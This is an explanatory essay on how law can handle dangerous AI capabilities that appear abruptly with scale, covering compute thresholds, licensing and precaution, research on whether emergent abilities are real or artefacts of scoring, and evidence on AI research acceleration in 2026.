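# Writing law for AI risks that appear abruptly with scale

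## Why sudden capabilities are hard to write law for

An abrupt capability is an ability that is absent or negligible in AI models at one scale and strong at the next scale tested. Researchers have reported such jumps in arithmetic, word puzzles and foreign-language question answering, though they disagree about whether the jumps are real or result from how testers score the answers. A dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, could appear in the same way, with little sign of it in the previous model to warn lawmakers.

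A legal rule needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that brings a duty into force. The obvious trigger is observed danger. A product hurts people, officials investigate, and restrictions follow. If a dangerous ability can appear between one model and the next, that sequence may start too late. But acting earlier may restrict many large models that turn out to be harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Early action can therefore entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

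### Scale and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, roughly 10,000 chips would need a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting to the government under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked.

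Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. But it is only a proxy for a proxy, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out: compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk. A trigger based on capability would track risk more closely, but developers can generally measure capability only after training.

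Raw operation counts also become less reliable as a measure over time, because better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by adjusting training compute upward for better algorithms and data, which makes models from different years comparable. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, a run of 10^25 operations with that method counts as 2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

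They also report that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet when they wrote, fine-tuning, which means further training on specialised data, usually took only about 1% of the main run's compute. A model could therefore gain a lot of ability while its operation count barely rose. They advise using compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers notification and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), then using the results to decide which safeguards are necessary.

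### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of the regulatory argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. A model's loss, roughly its error rate on the task it trains on, tends to fall smoothly as scale grows, but specific skills can improve quite suddenly. A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all.

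A missed ability also becomes a worse problem after release, because users find ways around the model's safeguards and copies of the model spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights (the trained parameters) of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A developer that overlooks a dangerous ability before such a release cannot recall the model.

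The examples in the paper cover three different things that "abrupt" can mean, and they call for different rules.

**A jump as scale grows.** Smaller language models failed at modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and larger ones succeeded. The useful rule here ties checks to scaling steps, which are fixed increases in scale, such as a doubling of effective compute, that trigger a check or legal duty. An annual inspection would miss the jump if a company trained a model sixteen times larger between inspections. Checking at every doubling leaves less growth between checks, but the ability could still appear within a single doubling. Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing copies of a model partway through training as well, which would catch some of these cases before the run ends.

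An ability can improve steadily with each doubling of training compute and still appear suddenly in calendar time if the doublings come fast. Forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so an authority reviewing its rules annually would have found that compute for the largest runs had doubled about twice since its last review. Short review cycles help, as does requiring developers to wait between one generation of models and the next.

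A capability can seem to appear suddenly because people have only just discovered how to elicit it. Users found that a language model became markedly better at solving problems when they asked it to reason step by step. The model had not changed, but nobody had tried the instruction before. A check timed for the next increase in scale would have come at the wrong moment, because the improvement didn't involve one. Such cases call for continued testing after release, a duty to report what users find, and a new risk assessment when the findings are significant.

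### Four legal tools

The law must specify what happens once a trigger is met. The basic options differ in who must prove what, and in what happens if the authority never responds.

| Tool | What the developer must do | Who bears the burden of proof | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority about the activity, without needing its consent | The authority, which needs grounds under some other power to intervene | The activity goes ahead |
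| Notify-and-wait rule | Tell the authority and hold off for a set time | Usually the authority, which must find grounds to object in time | The activity goes ahead when the period ends |
| Licence | Obtain permission before starting | The developer, who must show that the activity meets the standard | The activity remains forbidden |
| Liability or reporting after the event | Pay for harm, or report an incident, once it has happened | Usually the injured party or the authority | The activity continues, though injured people may still sue |

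Real statutes can mix these kinds of rule. A notify-and-wait rule can require the developer to submit test results, for instance, which moves part of the burden onto the developer without requiring permission. But the column on silence matters a great deal for abrupt capabilities, because an authority that has seen no evidence of danger has little to say. If it stays silent, the developer can release the model under a notify-and-wait rule but must keep waiting under a licence, as must the developers of every harmless model in the queue.

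The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes this reversal of the burden of proof in other industries. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the law treats them as hazardous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. For products that don't need prior approval, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to move the burden to producers case by case but declined to make that a general rule.

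Liability can prevent harm only through deterrence. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangerous abilities before release. That incentive weakens if the damage could cost more than the company owns, and it does little about abilities that nobody at the company thought to test for.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that requiring a licence for wide release might not be enough, since thieves can take a model before release and companies often use it internally first. They pointed to precedents for control during development. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the federal government. Still, they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look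 inadequate, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. That limit is reasonable because licensing is burdensome, but when a capability appears abruptly, the evidence needed to justify a licence may not exist beforehand.

### The precautionary principle

One answer is to stop requiring that evidence. The precautionary principle holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Its best-known wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), applies this rule to cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This is a fairly modest demand, since it removes one excuse for delay but still lets governments reject a measure that is too expensive for what it achieves.

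The European Commission extended the principle from the environment to human, animal and plant health and set out a procedure for applying it. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect, evaluate the available science, and then find that the science cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Their response should be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar cases, and they should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. The response can range from funding research to a total ban. It stays in place while the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk too high for society to accept, and officials review it as the science develops.

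The first step is hard to apply to abrupt capabilities, because someone has to name the harmful effect before the other steps can begin. That is easy for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which researchers have listed as risks for years. The Commission's version gives very little guidance on an ability that nobody has imagined.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), makes the best-known objection to the principle. Sunstein accepted weak versions such as Rio's but objected to the strong version, under which any possible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argued that the strong version, taken seriously, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Slow approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but also denies them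 good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Stricter limits on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million and saved between five and a little over a hundred lives a year, but the expense might also have pushed some households onto private wells with worse contamination. In Sunstein's view, people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks.

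The objection also applies to AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in or help defenders repair the flaws, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that defenders might gain more. They also warned that badly designed regulation could burden research on AI safety. Lawmakers considering a rule that held back every powerful model until its developer proved it safe would have to count the losses to defenders and to safety research too.

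A common reply is that the risks on each side are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that offshore oil drilling can cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, whereas saving energy carries no appreciable risk. Few choices about AI are that lopsided, but the reply suggests limiting the precautionary principle to the gravest dangers, and Sunstein himself later developed narrower versions of this kind.

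Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies the theory of financial options to irreversible harm. When regulators do not know how large or how likely such a harm is, it can be worth accepting some burden now to keep the ability to prevent it later. A waiting period before a company publishes a model's weights fits this reasoning well, because it delays publication but keeps open the choice not to publish. The case for delaying access through a company's own servers is weaker, since the company can usually switch that access off.

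In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three reasons for guarding against the worst case. People sometimes underrate the expected value of enormous losses. Politicians may put off precautions whose costs come at once and whose benefits lie far in the future. And risk, where one can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where one cannot. A one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of one death, and Sunstein had already written that such a chance deserves extremely serious attention. With an untested AI model, nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe with any confidence.

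He warned that, under both versions, regulation can also cause irreversible harm, and that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes more serious problems than it solves. The narrower principle therefore gives lawmakers a reason to act before there is proof when the stakes are extreme, but they must still decide which measure to take and how long to keep it.

### Adaptive regulation

The main alternative is adaptive regulation, in which lawmakers plan from the start to revise a rule as evidence comes in. Medicine has a version called adaptive licensing, in which a regulator approves a drug early for limited use and later widens or withdraws the approval. Sunstein outlined the general pattern in 2003, suggesting that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls.

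Compute thresholds would need revision. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower them as better algorithms produce capable models from less compute, and to raise them if models above the threshold prove to pose little danger. Revision can fail, as it did with US export controls on computers in the 1990s. The controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the Clinton administration raised the limit repeatedly, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective at best for several years.

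Much of the delay comes from procedure. A US agency that wants to amend a regulation generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, and then wait 30 to 60 days before the new rule takes effect. The stages up to the final rule can take from several months to several years. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so the largest training runs would grow eightfold during an amendment that took eighteen months. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

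Faster procedures help most when danger grows gradually, because regulators can then adjust the rule a little after each new finding. With an abrupt capability, the evidence could go from none to strong in a single training run, with no intermediate stage at which regulators would have ordered disclosure or further study. An adaptive law therefore still needs a default that states whether the developer may continue until regulators respond.

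## Are sudden abilities real or produced by the measure?

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether abrupt capabilities are real. Some point to graphs in which a skill stays near zero across successive models and then rises sharply. Others reply that the models were improving steadily and the scoring hid it. The answer affects how much warning lawmakers would have, because if the underlying improvement is steady, someone watching the right score could see a dangerous ability coming.

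### The first reports

Language models train by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls so regularly with scale that it forms a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic contrasted this with the irregular arrival of specific skills in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). A company can estimate in advance the loss a given budget will achieve, which makes a large training run a safer investment, but it can't tell which tasks the finished model will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

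Their clearest example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Google DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25% on this test. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

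A few months later Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such abilities their usual name, "emergent", and stressed that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. They plotted scores on eight tasks across five model families, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic script into ordinary spelling. Each prompt contained at most a few worked examples, followed by a new question. Scores stayed near chance until the models reached a certain scale, then rose well above chance.

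They also listed the training compute at which each ability first appeared. A selection shows how far apart the figures lie.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA (Google) | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
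| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling apart the senses of a word | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The highest figure is about 28,000 times the lowest, and even the highest is one-fortieth of the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order. The figure for a single ability also varies between model families. Basic arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10^22 operations in GPT-3 but only at about 10^23 in LaMDA. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such numbers. A compute threshold that covered one company's models with a given ability could easily miss another company's models with the same ability.

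The last row shows why regulators should be careful about negative results. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling word senses apart, even at its largest size. Its developers, who knew the model best, suspected its architecture and suggested trying a different one. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model without the suggested change, and it succeeded, so the problem had been scale rather than architecture.

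These early graphs have few points. The GPT-3 model that scored 80% on addition used more than thirteen times as much training compute as the one that scored 8%, and there was no model in between to test. The ability may have appeared suddenly or improved steadily over that range. A developer that tested at every doubling of compute would have had three more measurements between the two.

### The measurement objection

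Wei and colleagues had already noticed that giving credit only for a perfect answer can make gradual progress look like a sudden breakthrough. On six of the tasks they measured loss instead, and it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

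In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many reported jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of measure, while the models themselves improve smoothly.

Their illustration begins with a model of N parameters whose loss per token is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N grows. The probability that the model gets a single token right is then

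p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the test counts an answer only if all L tokens are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model passes with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers come out as follows.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
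| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token improves by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the rate of perfect answers rises more than eightfold. The same progress would look steady to a researcher who counted wrong tokens and sudden to one who counted perfect answers.

Small tests make the leap look sharper. At p = 0.50 the model produces a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions and seem to lack the ability entirely. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo named small tests as a second cause of apparent jumps, and too few measurements of large models as a third.

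They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using the four sizes that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

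For most other models the researchers had only published results, so they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many researchers. If the jumps came from the models themselves, they should appear under any reasonable measure. But of the 39 measures that BIG-Bench prefers, at most five showed any sign of them. Two measures accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Outputs from Google's LaMDA were available through BIG-Bench, so the researchers could rescore them. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities lie from the truth.

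In the last experiment, the researchers deliberately produced sudden abilities in vision models, where nobody had reported them before, as far as they knew. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. They got the same effect with networks that read handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

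This is strong evidence that a jump on a graph doesn't establish a jump in the model's abilities, but how much more it proves is less clear. Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, suggested to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The paper is more cautious. It explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

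### Whole tasks and partial scores

Even if every apparent jump in ability were produced by the measure, a regulator might still have little warning. Someone would need to know in advance which smoothly changing score to watch, and at what score the ability becomes dangerous.

Harm often depends on completing a whole task. A break-in to a computer network may need ten steps in a row to work, and an intruder who completes eight may get nothing. In that case the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and the table above describes the danger itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also say in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the quantity policymakers care about may be discontinuous by nature.

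The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If a task has a hundred steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task less than once in 150 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. An inspector who saw only the first and last of these models would reasonably describe the change as abrupt, even though accuracy per step had risen by only about five percentage points.

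The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard, which is rarely true of real tasks. Suppose a model performs nine steps of a job with 99% reliability but manages the tenth only 2% of the time. Its average score per step is 89%, but it completes the job in only about 2% of attempts. If the next model raises the tenth step to 90%, the average rises to 98% and the completion rate to 82%. An inspector watching the average would have seen a modest gain. To get a useful warning, the inspector would have had to know beforehand that the tenth step was the obstacle.

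The dangerous value also depends on the user. Someone who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, doesn't need a reliable model. At 11% per attempt, twenty independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Someone who has only one chance, because a failure would alert the victim, needs a much more reliable model. A model can therefore become dangerous at different points on the same curve for different crimes, so the law would need a judgment about the crime as well as a measurement of the model.

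Smoother measures are still useful, because a record of success at each step would show the hundred-step model getting close long before it finished a job. But such a record exists only for tasks that someone has thought of, divided into steps and tested.

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some abilities still appear to jump when researchers use scores that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and the conversion of phonetic script as examples. However, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed by simulation that one common partial-credit score, BLEU, which compares runs of words with a reference text, can change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. A jump in translation under such a score would therefore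 be weak evidence of a sudden ability.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer a better test. The researchers, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept the training corpus and architecture the same, varied model size and the amount of data, and tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

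On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart and two versions of a test of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with graded measures and found the same turning point.

In their results, the Brier score improved before the turning point, but this doesn't support Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, because the weaker models were only learning not to be confidently wrong. On a question with four options, someone who knows nothing and gives each option a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. The weaker models scored worse than that and slowly approached it, without gaining any of the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

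Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat and then rises gradually, so a developer that tested often would catch the ability while it was still weak. The ability would appear abruptly only if the tests were so far apart that they missed most of the rise.

Loss has drawbacks as a legal trigger, even though it might seem better than compute. For a fixed amount of data, Du and colleagues give loss as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the part that no increase in size can remove, N₀ is a constant and α is now positive. If a turning point is at a loss of η, a model needs N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters to reach it. Researchers have to know η to calculate that size, and they learn η by training models that pass it. Loss also depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 at one company doesn't mean the same as 2.2 at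 another. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on one public set of texts, with a correction for differences in vocabulary. An authority could require that, but it would still need a separate turning point for each dangerous ability.

### Why test scores resist prediction

Schaeffer's 2023 paper left open why models' test scores are hard to forecast if their underlying improvement is smooth. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated this question across five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests.

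On a multiple-choice question, the model gives the correct answer some probability out of all the text it could produce, and the logarithm of that probability tracks training compute closely. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The tester then discards all text except the listed answer options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced that share further.

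Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones, each of those gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly. So knowing the correct answer's exact probability at the next scale isn't enough to predict whether the model will choose it. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer or leave it the same.

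This later work makes the earlier finding less promising in practice. Using the Brier score made jumps disappear in the 2023 work, but in 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues found that it restored almost none of the lost predictability. A curve that looks smooth once the results are in can still be hard to extrapolate. They think modelling each wrong option separately might help, though for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

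In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing results and found that performance on downstream tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different validation data, could alter the trend completely. A regulator who relied on extrapolated test scores would be using a method that fails more often than it succeeds, with no dependable way to tell beforehand whether it will work for a new ability.

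### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to predict when a future model will score above chance on a task where every existing model scores at chance. This version of the problem matters most for safety. Ordinary extrapolation doesn't work here because the existing scores are flat.

They found that fine-tuning moves the turning point. If a model that cannot yet do a task gets extra training on examples of it, it may start to succeed, as though the researchers had borrowed the ability from a larger model. The more examples they used, the weaker the model that could succeed. The method runs as follows:

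1. Take a series of partly trained copies of a model, all of them still at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, and record the loss E at which performance starts to rise for each amount D.
3. Fit the curve E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants that the data determine.
4. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that a user would put in an ordinary prompt. The value of E there is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

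Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests of academic knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, using open models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four, the predicted loss at the turning point was within 0.1 of the actual loss. In some cases they could predict the turning point from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. The forecasts' range of uncertainty had a moderately long tail on the knowledge and mathematics tests.

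At the growth rate that Heim and Koessler reported for the largest runs, a fourfold increase gives about a year of notice, which would be enough for many of the legal steps an authority might want to take. That is the best case, and the researchers were checking their method against known answers, since larger models had already passed all four tests. The forecast shows when performance will rise above chance, but gives little indication of how quickly it will rise afterwards or when it will become dangerous.

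The method also needs training examples, often several hundred. These are easy to get for a school mathematics test. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, somebody would have to assemble dangerous instructions and train models on them, under security that few organisations have. The method cannot be used for abilities that nobody has thought of, because nobody would know which examples to fine-tune on.

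### Chance differences between training runs

All these forecasts assume that models of the same scale have the same ability. More recent work suggests that ability also depends on chance. Before training starts, a developer fills the model with random numbers, and the "seed" determines which ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different seeds. On some tasks, some runs acquired the skill and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose continuously.

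The evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute. The odds that a model gains an ability change smoothly with scale, but a single family of models, trained once at each size, can show a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on its random seeds. Zhao and colleagues saw this on multiple-choice questions, grammar, and artificial tasks with longer sequences than those in training. The split between seeds remained when they used continuous measures of loss, so scoring alone doesn't explain it.

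If one run in five at a certain scale acquires a dangerous skill, a safety test that trains one model at that scale will miss the skill 80% of the time, and a test that trains five will miss it about a third of the time. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the split between runs that acquire a skill and runs that don't could appear at scales well below the one where most runs succeed. A developer that trains many small copies might therefore find one that has the skill. Repeating runs at the largest scale to estimate the odds would be extremely expensive.

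*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks how skills appear within individual training runs. It uses Pythia, a set of open research models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Skills appeared abruptly, at times that varied with the seed, even though training as a whole was smooth. The jumps came when a model learned particular attention patterns, which are ways of picking out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. This is some of the best evidence that a jump can reflect a change inside the model. It also supports Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion that developers test partway through training, although a test at one checkpoint could still come just before the pattern forms.

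A smaller study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), deserves less weight. It used a model of only 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare letter by letter with five seeds. Around passes 230 to 250 through the text, the model moved from fragments to real words, and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The change wasn't visible in the loss curve. But the study tracks changes within a training run and doesn't compare models of different scales. It also counts a word as correct only if the whole word appears in Shakespeare's vocabulary, the kind of all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo warned about.

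Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that sudden gains on a test have little to do with emergence as scientists use the term. In physics or biology, it means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does without tracking each molecule. Such a change need not be sudden. They may well be right about the word, but a law doesn't need to use it, because a dangerous ability that appears between two inspections causes the same trouble whether or not the model has reorganised in this way.

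### What lawmakers can infer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's work is a good reason for lawmakers to regulate how developers test. A law could require results for each step of a dangerous task as well as for the whole, enough questions to detect rare successes, and the scores of smaller models alongside those of the newest. These duties are a light burden compared with a ban or a licence. Results for each step also allow a rule to take effect earlier. In the ten-step example, a rule that applies once a model completes the whole task in half of its attempts takes effect at about 93% reliability per step, while a rule set at 80% per step takes effect when the model still fails the whole task about nine times in ten. But the earlier rule also catches models that would never have become dangerous, and someone has to choose the steps.

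Showing after the fact that a curve was smooth is much easier than finding the right curve beforehand, so the same work does not imply that dangerous abilities will be predictable. Schaeffer's later research explains part of why predicting them is harder.

The evidence for real jumps supports a different rule: a test result that finds no dangerous ability should expire. When a model fails at a dangerous task, an authority can infer rather little about a much larger model, and somewhat less than it would like about another model of the same size. Snell and colleagues could predict abilities across at most a fourfold increase in compute, and then only in some cases and with training examples for the task. A law that let one set of results cover a tenfold increase would rely on longer-range prediction than any of these studies has demonstrated.

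This evidence does not show that every larger model is likely to have a hidden catastrophic ability. Performance improved steadily from the beginning on eight of the 12 question sets in Du and colleagues' experiment, and the recorded jumps mostly concern sums, examinations and word games. That is a weak basis for requiring a licence for all large models, but it is enough to justify frequent checks and some delay before wide release. If nobody has written a test for an ability, there is no curve to watch, and a law can guard against it only with duties that don't depend on a test result, such as a waiting period or an initial limit on who may use a new model.

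## How much warning did the advances of 2026 give?

Most experiments on abrupt capabilities used older models and examination-style tests. The advances of 2026 provided a larger test under less controlled conditions. AI models improved quickly at AI research, mathematics and finding flaws in software, and several forecasters had written down what they expected. At one leading company, broad measures of ability rose about twice as fast as before, while the number of famous mathematical problems solved rose far more steeply. Only people inside the companies could see some of the clearest early signs.

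### The trend that forecasters were following

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half of the time. Understanding AI lists time horizons for software tasks, and readers can use them to calculate how fast the figure was doubling.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
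|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours | about 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 3 months |

At the last of these rates, an inspector who visited once a year would find models handling tasks sixteen times as long as the year before.

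The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

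### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

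The results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

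The public evidence comes from a composite score. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. On Anthropic's version, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. So the public data alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

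METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

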